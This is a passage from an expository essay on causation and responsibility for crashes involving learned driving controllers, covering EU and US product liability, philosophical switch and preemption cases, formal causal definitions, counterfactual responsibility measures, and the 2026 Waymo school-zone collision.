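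One dispute on appeal is what a finding of liability implies. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group supporting Tesla, points out that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, which requires a defective product but not carelessness. Punitive damages require serious wrongdoing. The group argues that a company which followed industry standards and kept improving its warnings did nothing that serious, especially when the jury put most of the fault on the driver. The distinction is sound, because a finding that Autopilot was defective doesn't establish how badly anyone at Tesla behaved.

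### Product liability in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), software counts as a product, and a provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

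Several of the rules address problems that Matthias raised. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) says that courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer also can't escape liability by saying that a defect arose later if it came from software or updates under the manufacturer's control. According to Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive*, a court can presume that a product was defective if the company withholds relevant evidence. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

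Under the directive, importers, and sometimes distributors and online platforms, can also be liable, so that a victim can find at least one party to claim against. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer itself, according to Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?*. This could matter for systems like the one by Gao and colleagues, who retrained part of an open-source driving model. Volunteers who release free software outside any business are exempt, but a carmaker that builds the software into a car it sells may be liable.

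The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. Member states had to write the rules into national law by the same date. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that by June 2026 only Hungary had done so, while ten other countries had published drafts. On 4 December Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft, although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed treating software similarly in October 2026 and is still consulting on the proposal.

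A separate AI Liability Directive would have addressed further gaps in the ordinary rules, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). National law therefore still governs most fault-based claims. Matheson advises companies to decide in advance who can change each safety-critical digital part, who reviews its performance and who orders a correction. A company that did this would know who was accountable before anything went wrong.

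In Matthias's example of the robot dog, the family could claim for the child's injury if the dog was defective, even if nobody at the manufacturer could have predicted that it would learn to gallop. The executive on the 34th floor, who missed a meeting, would probably get nothing, because the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data.

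## Switch cases: changing the route but not the outcome

An engineer stands beside a railway switch as a train approaches. If she leaves the switch alone, the train will take the right-hand track. She flips it, and the train takes the left-hand track instead. The two tracks rejoin further on, so the train reaches the station either way.

Ned Hall, who distinguished dependence from production, devised this case. As in the false alarm, the outcome would have happened whatever the agent did. But the controller in the false alarm seems to have caused the collision, whereas the engineer does not seem to have caused the train to arrive. McHugh, in *Unraveling Sartorio's Difference-Making Principle*, observes that it sounds wrong to say the train reached the station because she flipped the switch.

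A learned controller makes this kind of choice whenever it picks a lane or a path around an obstacle. If every option ends in the same crash, different parameters would have changed only how the car got there.

### Transitivity

People often treat causation as transitive, meaning that if A caused B and B caused C, then A caused C. A billiard player who hits one ball into a second, which knocks a third into a pocket, has caused the third ball to drop. The same reasoning leads to the unwelcome conclusion that flipping the railway switch caused the train to arrive, since the flip caused the train to be on the left-hand track and its journey along that track caused it to reach the station.

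David Lewis could not easily give up transitivity. According to Halpern and Pearl (2013) in *Causes and Explanations*, he insisted on it partly to deal with preemption. As Yablo (2000) explains in *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation*, preemption shows that an effect need not depend on its cause, but a theory that adds chains of dependence to cover preemption counts too many things as causes.

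Halpern and Pearl take another counterexample from Hall. Billy has a serious but not fatal disease, and Monday's doctor gives him his medicine. Tuesday's doctor would have treated him if Monday's had forgotten. One dose is harmless, but two are lethal. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's doctor to do nothing, and that inaction kept Billy alive. Yet Monday's treatment didn't keep Billy alive, because without it he would have had his one dose on Tuesday.

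The two links in such a chain may involve different contrasts. Lee and Bareinboim discuss Jonathan Schaffer's proposal that causal claims have the form "this rather than that caused this rather than that". The flip caused the train to be on the left-hand track rather than the right-hand one, which made no difference to whether it arrived. Its arrival depended on being on a working track rather than a broken one, and the flip didn't cause that.

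In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall argues that production is transitive but dependence is not. This helps with Billy, whose survival depended on an omission. It helps less with the train, because a continuous physical process runs along the left-hand track to the station. To exclude the flip as a cause, one would have to say that moving the rails guided the train without producing its journey.

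### Sartorio's principle

Carolina Sartorio, who devised the button cases, noticed that leaving the switch alone would have made no more difference to the arrival than flipping it did. In *Causes As Difference-Makers* (2005) she proposed a principle:

If C caused E, then, had C not occurred, C's absence would not have caused E.

Suppose flipping the switch caused the train's arrival. If the engineer hadn't flipped it, the train would have reached the same station by the other track, and there would have been equally good reason to say that not flipping it caused the arrival. The principle doesn't allow both to be causes, so the flip was not a cause.

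In the false alarm, by contrast, if the controller had not braked, the monitor would have, and the lorry would still have hit the car. But the monitor's braking would have caused that collision, not the controller's failure to brake. The principle therefore allows the controller's command to be a cause, even though the collision didn't depend on it. *Conditional Perfection in the Semantics of Causal Claims* (McHugh 2024) shows that ordinary dependence automatically satisfies the principle. If E would not have occurred without C, then C's absence could not have caused E, because there would have been no E to cause.

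The principle can rule out a candidate cause but can't show that a candidate is a cause. It also uses "caused" on both sides, so applying it requires a view about what absences cause. Beckers and Vennekens built their definition on a similar idea. Without information about timing, it gives the wrong result in the false alarm case because the NESS test counts not braking as another route to the collision, which makes the command look like one position of a switch.

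McHugh offers a simpler equivalent, which he calls the Perfection Principle. If C caused E, then there is some statement X for which two things hold:

- if C occurred, X would be true
- it is not the case that, if C did not occur, the matching statement would be true, where the matching statement is X with "not C" in place of "C" throughout

He proves that the two principles are equivalent given five assumptions, most of them about how conditionals work. One direction of the proof takes X to be the statement "C caused E", but the advantage of the new version is that X need not mention causation. Suppose a theory counts C as a cause of E whenever a series of events leads from C to E. The theory will obey Sartorio's principle if it also requires that no such series would have led from C's absence to E. In the train case, a series would have led from the unflipped switch down the right-hand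 track to the station, so the amended theory does not count the flip as a cause. *An Analysis of Difference Making* (2024) starts from a different definition and also arrives at something equivalent to Sartorio's principle.

All this assumes that the flip is not a cause, which has little experimental support. McHugh cites experiments by Clare Walsh and Steven Sloman for the judgement that Suzy's rock broke the bottle even though Billy's would otherwise have broken it. For the train, he relies on how the sentences sound. The billiard-ball results of Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people might give the flip some credit for how the train arrived, particularly if one track were slower. However, a switch doesn't push the train the way one billiard ball pushes another.

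### Flipper and Reconnecter

In *Disjunctive causes* (2006), Sartorio adds a second agent. Günther retells the story in *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models* roughly as follows. Someone is tied to the line beyond the point where the two tracks rejoin. The right-hand track has a gap. Flipper sends the train left, and Reconnecter repairs the right-hand track before the train would have reached the gap. The train kills the person on the line.

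If Flipper had acted alone, the death would have depended on the flip, because the right-hand track was broken. If Reconnecter had acted alone, the death would have depended on the repair. Since both acted, the death depended on neither act. Sartorio holds that each act deprives the other of its power to cause the death, and that the cause is the fact that at least one of them acted. She reasons similarly about Two Buttons, where the two people fail to act.

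Günther models the case with one equation, in which the person dies if Flipper flips or Reconnecter repairs. On Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition, each act is a cause, because the death would have depended on it if the other person had done nothing. Their definition doesn't allow the "either–or" fact to be a cause, so Günther extends the framework to allow causes of that form. A conditional that begins "if Flipper flips or Reconnecter repairs" is true if its consequence follows in all three situations: both act, only Flipper acts, or only Reconnecter acts. The extension makes it possible to state Sartorio's verdict but doesn't show that it is correct.

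His equation leaves out which track the train took. Adding a variable for each track gives:

- TL = F (the train takes the left-hand track if Flipper flips)
- TR = R and not TL (it takes the right-hand track if Reconnecter has repaired it and the train isn't on the left)
- D = TL or TR (death)

These equations are the same as those for the false alarm, with Flipper in place of the controller and Reconnecter in place of the monitor's alarm. Under both the modified Halpern–Pearl definition and CNESS, the flip is therefore a cause of the death and the repair is not. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that the controller caused its collision but Flipper did not cause the death. The obvious difference, which the equations do not represent, is that Flipper redirected a train that was already coming, while the controller started the braking itself.

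Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, holds that people are blameworthy for an outcome if and only if their poor quality of will caused it. On that view, if Flipper acted from malice but his malice caused no death, he is to blame at most for what he tried to do.

### Two blocked lanes

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s on a two-lane road when a barrier falls across each lane, 10 m ahead. The car brakes at once at 7.5 m/s², but it needs 15 m to stop. It goes left if a learned parameter λ is positive and right otherwise. Here λ is 0.6, so the car goes left. Ignoring the small extra distance needed to change lanes, it hits the left-hand barrier at √(15² − 2 × 7.5 × 10) ≈ 8.7 m/s.

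Changing λ affects whether the vehicle hits the left-hand barrier, but not whether it collides with something. By Sartorio's principle, the choice of lane did not cause the collision, because there would have been equally good reason to say that choosing the right-hand lane caused one.

The controller as a whole may still be responsible for the collision. Suppose another learned parameter sets the car's speed. At 12 m/s the car would have stopped in 9.6 m, just short of either barrier. So the collision depended on the speed parameter but not on the lane parameter, although both belong to the same controller.

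The choice of lane can also influence the collision without affecting whether it happens. In the table, the left-hand barrier stays at 10 m, which gives an impact at 8.7 m/s after 0.85 s of braking, while the distance to the right-hand barrier varies.

| Right-hand barrier at (m) | Impact speed in the right-hand lane (m/s) | Time to impact (s) | Effect of having gone left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.2 | 0.63 | 1.6 m/s slower |
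| 10 | 8.7 | 0.85 | same speed |
| 12 | 6.7 | 1.11 | 2.0 m/s faster |
| 14 | 3.9 | 1.48 | 4.8 m/s faster |

The car crashes in every row, but the choice of lane affects where it crashes in all of them, and when and how hard in three. Lewis defined influence in terms of whether, when and how an event occurs, so the choice can influence a crash that is certain to happen. In the top row, for example, going left made the crash later and milder.

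Lewis could reply that he required a substantial range of alterations. Every positive value of λ gives exactly the same crash, which changes only if λ falls below zero, so λ has less influence than a braking distance does. But he also counted chains of influence as causation. The choice of lane influenced the car's approach to the left-hand barrier, and the details of that approach influenced the impact, so the choice is a cause of the collision even when the two barriers are equally far away. That result might be acceptable in a theory of causation. It is harder to accept if influence is enough for responsibility, because the controller would then be responsible for a crash that would have happened in either lane.

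Halpern and Pearl deal with this kind of influence by describing the outcome more precisely. In their version of the delayed forest fire, April rain prevents a fire in May, and lightning starts one in June. On their definition, the rain caused there to be a fire in June rather than May, but it didn't cause there to be a fire. Similarly, with the right-hand barrier at 14 m, going left caused an impact at 8.7 rather than 3.9 m/s, but it didn't cause a collision. If a passenger died who would have survived the slower impact, the death counterfactually depended on the choice of lane. The choice is a true switch only if the lanes are equally bad for the outcome in question, which may be rare on real roads.

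### Verdicts on the lane and the false alarm

With both barriers at 10 m, four variables describe the crash:

- G = 1 if the car goes left, and 0 if it goes right
- HL = G (the car hits the left-hand barrier)
- HR = not G (the car hits the right-hand barrier)
- C = HL or HR (collision)

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition lets us hold HR at its actual value of 0 while changing G to 0. The car is then in the right-hand lane but doesn't hit the barrier there, and C is 0, so going left counts as a cause of the collision. The corresponding step in the false alarm was to hold the monitor's brakes off, which could happen if the monitor were broken. It is much stranger to suppose that a car that can't stop doesn't hit the barrier in front of it.

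The NESS test counts going left as a cause because it was sufficient for hitting the left-hand barrier, which was sufficient for the collision. CNESS also counts it as a cause, because going right would have led to the collision by a different path. Beckers and Vennekens's definition does not, because going right would have passed the NESS test too. Lee and Bareinboim also examine a 2025 definition by Beckers for models that involve chance, and find that it has the same problem with switches as CNESS.

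| Definition | Going left (switch) | Controller's command in the false alarm (preemption) |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | no | no |
| Lewis's influence, with chains | cause | cause |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | cause | cause |
| NESS | cause | cause |
| Beckers–Vennekens, without times | no | no |
| CNESS | cause | cause |
| Beckers's 2025 definition | cause | cause |
| Productive actual causation | no | cause |

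If the intuitions behind the two cases are right, a correct definition should give "no" for the lane and "cause" for the command. Only the definition in the last row, which Lee and Bareinboim published in May 2026, gives both.

### Productive actual causation

Lee and Bareinboim combine dependence with production. On their definition, X = x caused an outcome if there is another value x′ for X, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty) with values chosen for them, such that:

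1. *Dependence.* With X at x′ and W at the chosen values, the outcome would not happen, and no smaller part of these changes could prevent it.
2. *Production.* Some path leads from X to the outcome through variables outside W. Every intermediate variable on the path changes its value under these changes, and each is itself a cause of the outcome by the same definition.
3. *Asymmetry.* In a model where X is x′, x′ does not meet conditions 1 and 2 for the same outcome.

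The values chosen for W need not be the actual ones, but W may include only variables that would have stayed the same if X had been x′. If the car had gone right, both lane variables, HL and HR, would have been different, so neither can go into W. Changing G alone leaves C at 1, so condition 1 fails and going left was not a cause.

In the false alarm, the monitor's alarm would have been on whatever the controller did, so it can go into W. If the controller doesn't command braking and the alarm is off, nothing brakes and there is no collision. Neither change alone would prevent the collision, so condition 1 holds. The path runs from the command through the car's braking on that command, and this braking is itself a cause by similar reasoning. Condition 3 holds because, if the controller had not braked, changing that to braking would still have led to a collision, whatever the alarm did, so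 not braking would have failed condition 1. The command therefore caused the collision. The alarm did not, because its only path runs through the monitor's braking, which stays at 0 throughout.

Condition 3 is close to Sartorio's principle, and it matters when a model has a variable for each barrier instead of each impact. The equation is then C = (G and BL) or (not G and BR), where BL and BR are 1 if the left-hand and right-hand barriers are in place. The barriers don't depend on the lane, so either can go into W. Going left meets condition 1 because the right-hand lane would have been safe with the right-hand barrier gone. But going right would also have met condition 1, with the left-hand barrier gone, so condition 3 excludes going left.

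Lee and Bareinboim claim only that, as far as they know, theirs is the first definition based on structural causal models alone to give the right answer in all the standard cases on which earlier definitions disagree. Someone could still find a counterexample, as happened with earlier definitions. Their definition also covers only single-variable causes, and they leave joint causes for later work.

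### When preemption looks like a switch

The definition's success with the false alarm depends on how much detail the model contains. Suppose an investigator treats the alarm as part of the background and writes only that the car brakes if the controller commands it, or if the controller doesn't and the monitor does. With the alarm on, this reduces to

C = L or not L

which has the same form as the railway switch. Lee and Bareinboim argue that any definition that rejects switches must reject the controller's command here as well. To recover the expected answer, the investigator has to add variables for the steps that lead to the collision, or give the outcome separate values for the different ways in which it can come about.

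Early preemption is a harder case. Suppose the controller's command turns the monitor off at once, before the car has begun to brake, and suppose again that the alarm is part of the background. Without the command, the car's braking on the command and the monitor's state would both have been different, so neither can go into W. The collision would have happened anyway, so condition 1 fails and the command is not a cause. But it is hard to believe that the controller caused the crash if the monitor was waiting for the car to brake, yet did not cause it if the controller had already turned the monitor off. Lewis's chains of dependence handle this case easily.

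Lee and Bareinboim suggest two remedies. One is to treat a collision due to the controller and a collision due to the monitor as different outcomes. Halpern and Pearl considered doing the same for Suzy and Billy's rocks but thought it bordered on cheating, because the modeller must already know the cause.

The other remedy borrows a legal doctrine, *novus actus interveniens*, under which another person's voluntary act can break a chain of causation. The modeller marks that person's act as voluntary and holds it fixed as it actually happened. This would work if the backup were a human safety driver who saw the car braking and kept her foot off the pedal, but a program that the command turns off presumably doesn't act voluntarily. The causal verdict would depend on whether the backup was a person or a program, and Sartorio argued in the button cases that this difference can't affect what someone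 else caused.

### Choosing the variables

Halpern and Pearl found in 2001 that whether flipping the railway switch causes the train's arrival depends on the model. The flip isn't a cause if a single variable represents the track, left or right, but it is if "the train takes the left-hand track" and "the train takes the right-hand track" are separate variables. They argue that the difference is justified because the two variables represent two mechanisms, either of which could fail without the other, and the possibility of a track failure makes the flip a cause.

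This is reasonable if the failure was what Whittle calls a serious possibility. If the right-hand barrier could still have given way harmlessly when the car reached it, going left made a collision more likely. If the barrier was certain to hold, merely being able to imagine it failing doesn't make the choice of lane matter to this crash.

Halpern and Pearl noticed that adding a fanciful possibility to a model can make an event count as a cause when it wasn't one. Suppose a factory machine cuts off Fred's finger, and surgeons reattach it so well that it works again a month later. The accident didn't cause him to have a working finger. But if the model includes a loan shark who might have been waiting outside to cut off the same finger and throw it away, the accident becomes a cause of the working finger because it would have saved Fred from him, even though no loan shark was there. They suggest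 ranking possibilities by how surprising they are, so that fanciful ones count for less.

Productive actual causation also has this problem. In the two-lane example, whether going left is a cause of the collision depends on which barriers have variables in the model, even though the car does exactly the same thing in each case. With no variables for the barriers, going left is not a cause. With a variable for the right-hand barrier only, the equation becomes C = G or BR, which has the same form as the equation for two fires that are each enough to burn down a building. Lee and Bareinboim count each fire as a cause, so going left is now a cause too. With a variable for the left-hand barrier as well, condition 3 applies and going left is again not a cause.

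Hall called it "plainly silly" to make causation relative to a model. Lee and Bareinboim answer that the relativity is useful because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model represents the situation better. Halpern showed that under his and Pearl's definition, verdicts can alternate endlessly between "cause" and "not a cause" as a modeller adds variables. Lee and Bareinboim prove that this doesn't happen under their definition in Halpern's construction, but they leave open whether their verdicts are fully stable.

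Other philosophers try to stop causal verdicts from depending on which variables a model includes. Gallow's *How to Trace a Causal Process* gives a theory that obeys Sartorio's principle and on which a causal claim still holds when variables are added to the model. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* presents a theory meant to give the same verdicts after an inessential variable is removed. An investigator who used the second theory would still have to decide which variables were inessential.

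Until people agree on this, each side in a dispute over a crash can choose the variables that suit it. A manufacturer would describe the choice of lane with one variable, and a claimant who wanted to blame that choice would use two. Neither would be making a mathematical mistake. It is more useful to examine the right-hand barrier to find out whether it could in fact have given way. An investigator could also report the verdicts from several reasonable models, and rely on a verdict only if every model gave it.

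Such a check is harder inside a neural network, where there is no roadside barrier to inspect. Changing a parameter may send the same information through different internal units without changing the steering command, which would be a switch within the controller. The modeller must again decide whether those units count as one route or two.

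## Which changes to the parameters count

After choosing the model's variables, an investigator still has to define "different parameters". For the braking car, 15 m was an obvious alternative to 12 m, but a large network like Kieto's has no such obvious alternative. If every possible setting counts, the parameter test becomes trivial.

### Why the unrestricted test is trivial

Suppose a car crashed, and some sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, a_T that it was physically able to take would have avoided the crash. If the car had taken those actions, with the barrier, the weather and everything else outside it unchanged, its sensors would have returned observations o₁, o₂, …, o_T. Let f be a policy that answers o₁ with a₁, o₂ with a₂ and so on, and responds to any other observations arbitrarily.

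1. The run begins as it actually did, so f receives o₁ and returns a₁.
2. Whenever f has returned the first t actions on the list, the car is exactly where those actions would have put it. It therefore receives the next observation on the list, and f returns the next action.
3. So f carries out the whole sequence, and the car doesn't crash.

A network with enough parameters can reproduce f closely, which is sufficient if the actions leave a little room for error. Some setting of the parameters would therefore have prevented the crash. Conversely, any setting that prevents a crash does so through a sequence of actions the car could have taken. So with a flexible enough network, the answer to the parameter test is yes exactly when the crash was avoidable. That answer depends on the scene and on what the car could physically do, and would be the same whichever parameters the car had been using.

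The proof assumes that no two identical observations on the list require different actions, because f can give only one output for each input. Including a clock or some memory in the inputs solves this problem by making such observations distinguishable.

If every possible change to the parameters counts, the test means little for accidents that nobody could have foreseen. When the barrier fell off a lorry 10 m ahead of the braking car, no value of θ would have prevented the collision. But a large network has settings that would have prevented it by slowing the car a few seconds earlier at the sight of some billboard, for no good reason. Replacing the one-parameter rule with a large network therefore changes whether the crash counts as preventable. A useful test has to exclude such settings.

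### Nearness in parameter space

One option is to count only parameter values close to the actual ones, much as Lewis asked for alterations that were not too distant. This requires a measure of distance, and the obvious measure gives different results for controllers that behave identically.

Suppose the car calculates its braking distance by multiplying a fixed input of 3 m by two weights in turn. The product of the weights is the gain. A gain of 4 gives the earlier figure of 12 m, and a gain of 5 gives the 15 m that would have prevented the collision. The table shows three cars with a gain of 4 and, for each, the smallest change in the weights that raises the gain to 5, measured as the straight-line distance between the old and new pairs of weights.

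| Weights | Nearest weights with a gain of 5 | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (2.24, 2.24) | 0.33 |
| (1, 4) | (1.23, 4.07) | 0.24 |
| (0.1, 40) | (0.125, 40) | 0.025 |

All three cars brake at 12 m on every road, but if an investigator counted only changes smaller than 0.3, the collision would depend on the parameters of the second and third cars and not on those of the first. This is because a small increase in one weight raises the gain by that increase times the other weight, so a small change to one weight has a large effect on the gain when the other weight is large.

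The same is possible in real networks, many of which use units that pass on positive signals and block negative ones. An engineer can double such a unit's incoming weights and bias, halve its outgoing weights, and get the same output. Someone who wanted to make a controller look responsible could rewrite it this way until a tiny change to its parameters would have prevented the crash.

Measuring proportional changes solves the problem for these three cars, since each needs a rise of about 12% in both weights. It doesn't solve the problem in general. A fourth car might also brake at 12 m, but by adding the results of two such pairs of weights, each supplying 6 m. It would need the same 12% rise in four weights instead of two, which most measures would count as a larger change.

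### Nearness in behaviour

Since these cars differ only in their parameters, it seems better to compare what controllers do. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier, 2023) begins with single runs of a system. On its definition, passing through a set of states C caused a bad outcome if, among the runs that avoid C, those most similar to the actual run all avoid the outcome.

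The result depends on what "similar" means. In one example from Parreaux and colleagues, the actual run passes through steps labelled a, b, c and d, visits the suspected state and ends badly. Two other runs avoid that state, and both leave the actual run at the first opportunity. One has the labels a, b, c, d and ends well, while the other has a, b, a, d and ends badly. If similarity means sharing a long beginning, the two alternatives tie, and since one ends badly, the suspected state was not a cause. If similarity means having few labels that differ, the first alternative is closer, and the suspected state was a cause. Parreaux and colleagues leave the question of which measures suit which situations to future experiments.

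They then extend the definition to strategies. A strategy is to a run what a controller is to a single drive. A set of states C is a cause of a strategy's loss if all the nearest strategies that avoid C win. For the braking car, let the distance between two rules be the difference between their values of θ, and let C contain every state in which the car is less than 15 m from the barrier and not braking. The nearest rule that avoids C has a θ of 15 m, and with it the car stops in time, so C was a cause. If C contains only those states less than 13 m from the barrier, the nearest rule has a θ of 13 m and the car still crashes, so C was not a cause.

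The word "all" makes this definition stricter than the parameter test, which requires only that some alternative would have worked. But the definition doesn't reliably exclude the billboard change. One natural measure of the distance between two strategies is the number of states in which they choose differently. By that measure, a controller that differs from the original only by slowing down at one billboard is very close to it. A controller that takes speed into account on every road is much further away, because it chooses differently in many states. The measure can therefore rank a patch that only hindsight would suggest as closer to the original than the repair an engineer would want.

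Finding the nearest winning strategy can also be very hard. Parreaux and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether changing at most k decisions can make a losing strategy win, so no known method is fast in every case.

Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, turn distance into a degree of responsibility. Chockler, a co-author, devised the earlier score with Halpern. The new one reflects how far things would have to move as well as how many:

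responsibility = 1 / (1 + d)

Here d is the size of the smallest change that involves the candidate and alters the outcome. In one simulated crash on a track, removing any one of five obstacles would have changed the outcome, so all five had a responsibility of 1 under the old score. The new scores, estimated from 200 random rearrangements of the obstacles, ranged from 0.36 to 0.90. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 had the three highest scores, and they were enough to reproduce the crash without the others.

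Yaacov and colleagues tested the score on two driving simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive, whose cars are controlled by neural networks. They collected 100 failures for each type of track, with 10 to 14 obstacles, and ranked the obstacles by responsibility to speed up the search for a set sufficient for the crash. The search consistently took fewer simulations, often far fewer, with rankings based on distance than with rankings based on counting. When they searched for every such set, the relevant obstacles came up sooner with the distance-based ranking in 74 of 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, and the two rankings tied in the other.

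These are good results for a search method. But the experiments moved the obstacles and didn't change the networks, so they tested how the crashes depended on the scene, not on the parameters. The formula has two problems when applied to θ. First, the score depends on the unit of measurement. The collision needed a change of 3 m, which gives a score of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, but the same distance in feet gives about 0.09. Second, the score is backwards as a measure of the controller's responsibility, because a worse controller is further from one that would have stopped and so scores lower. A car with a θ of 14 m was only a metre short and scores 0.5, while a car with a θ of 5 m scores about 0.09.

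### A scale from the best policy to the worst

The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) avoids that reversal by placing the actual policy between two extremes. Let P be the probability that the actual policy leads to the outcome from a given state, and let P_min and P_max be the lowest and highest probabilities that any permitted policy could achieve. Then

agency = P_max − P_min

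intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Agency measures how much any policy could have affected the outcome. The quotient is 0 if the policy does as much as possible to avoid the outcome and 1 if it does as much as possible to bring it about. For a whole run, Cano Córdoba averages both over the states, giving the quotient more weight where agency is high.

Slowing down at one billboard has no special advantage, because the probabilities are calculated forward from each state and no policy can predict when a barrier will fall. A policy that never moves the car still has one, so Cano Córdoba restricts the permitted policies. In his experiment, a car hits a pedestrian who has stepped out near a parked truck on a slippery road, and he excludes policies that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 m.

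The driver in that experiment was a program Cano Córdoba had written to hit the pedestrian if it could. In the original run its quotient was 0.73 but its agency was only 0.18, because the slippery road gave any driver little control. He required an agency of at least 0.5 for a verdict, and a quotient of at least 0.75 for evidence of intention or at most 0.25 for evidence against it. He therefore generated similar runs with a less slippery road, a bolder or more timid pedestrian, or no truck in the way. He also tested a reckless driver and a cautious one.

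| Driver | Runs examined | Intention quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits pedestrian if possible | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intention |
| Ignores pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | none |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against intention |

The verdicts match the designs, but he wrote all three drivers himself and calls the experiment a demonstration. He also warns that the method can mistake a fault for a purpose. For example, a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80 would appear to speed in slow zones on purpose.

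The braking car has the same problem. At 15 m/s, the car would stop under some braking rules and crash under others. It crashes under its own rule, so its quotient is 1. Averaging over approaches at 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 m/s lowers the quotient to about 0.33, because the car crashes only at 14 and 15 m/s. Neither figure is evidence of a purpose, since the car does nothing except brake at 12 m.

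Judson and colleagues separate faults from purposes by asking specific questions about what their simulated car would have done in other situations, rather than by taking an average. A reasonable driver, an impatient one and one trying to cause crashes could all have pulled out as the car did. Of the three, only the reasonable driver might have stayed put if the other car's turn signal had been different. If the simulated car had arrived first and the other car hadn't been signalling a turn, only the malicious driver would have waited until the other car was close enough to hit.

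The quotient also depends heavily on which policies are permitted. Suppose the actual policy has a 0.3 chance of a crash and the best has a 0.1 chance. If the worst permitted policy has a 0.9 chance, the quotient is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which counts as evidence against intention. If the investigator excludes every policy with a chance above 0.4, the quotient rises to 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.67 and the result is inconclusive. The mathematics does not determine which kinds of driving deserve consideration, so the investigator has to decide.

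### A reference controller set by a norm

Lawyers make that decision openly by comparing what happened with what should have happened. In the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, treats a product's design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product unsafe. Some states use other tests, as Florida did in the Tesla case. Under the Restatement's test, a setting that slows the car at one billboard would not count as a reasonable alternative, because no engineer had a reason to choose it. A car that never moves would not count either.

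Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is for allowing vehicles onto the road, and it does not specify what such a driver would have done in a particular crash.

Companies answer that question with simulations. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the federal crash investigator, reports that a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old pupil who was crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that the child stood up and walked to the pavement, and that Waymo later reported minor injuries to the road-safety regulator.

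Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the child came out from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, which it describes as peer-reviewed, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that is right, the difference mattered a great deal, because an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

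The comparison is very sensitive to reaction time. If the model driver braked at 7.5 m/s², as the car did, starting to brake about 0.3 s sooner would have been enough to bring its result from 14 mph down to the car's 6 mph.

It matters more what "the same situation" includes. Waymo's comparison starts with both drivers travelling at 17 mph. Suppose the model driver takes 1 s to react. If she hits the child at 14 mph, she must have first seen the child about 8.8 m before the point of impact. At 13 mph, she would have needed only about 8.1 m to react and stop. A careful driver who had already slowed down for the school might therefore not have hit the child, even with slower reactions than the car's.

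The regulator, NHTSA (2026), is investigating whether the car was cautious enough, given that the collision happened during drop-off hours with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. According to Axios, Waymo says the car performed as planned, which makes it more important to ask whether the plan should have been to drive more slowly. The company's comparison may be accurate about the last second before the impact and still leave out the most important decision, which was how fast to drive in those conditions.

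### When the alternative strays too far

A slower car would also have reached the parked SUV later. The child might already have crossed, or might have seen the car and waited. The further an alternative departs from what happened, the harder it is to infer from the actual events how it would have turned out.

*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) shows exactly when this information runs out. A Markov decision process is a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. To work out what would have happened in a particular run if the actions had been different, an investigator infers from the run what the chance events must have been like, then replays it with the new actions and the same chance events.

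Kazemi and colleagues use a standard way of representing chance, in which every possible next state s receives a score:

score of s = log(probability of s) + G_s

G_s is a random number, and the state with the highest score occurs. Observing which state occurred gives information only about the random numbers of states that were possible at that moment, because an impossible state could not have occurred whatever its random number was. So if the alternative action can lead only to states that were impossible in the actual run, nothing observed at that step helps predict its result, and the prediction is the same as for any car in that position.

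Suppose a car brakes in the left-hand lane, where it has a 0.1 chance of sliding, and it slides. The model predicts that the car would also have slid if it had braked harder in the same lane, with the same possible results and the same odds. If it had braked in the right-hand lane, where the chance of sliding was also 0.1, its predicted chance of sliding would still be 0.1, because sliding in the right-hand lane was not a possible result of what the car actually did. An engineer might suspect that the whole road was wet, but to account for this she would need a model with a variable for the wetness that both lanes share.

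Earlier methods limited how many actions an alternative run could change, but even one early change can lead to completely different states. Kazemi and colleagues instead require the alternative run to stay within k steps of a point where the observed run is still informative. A larger k lets the alternative differ more from the observed run.

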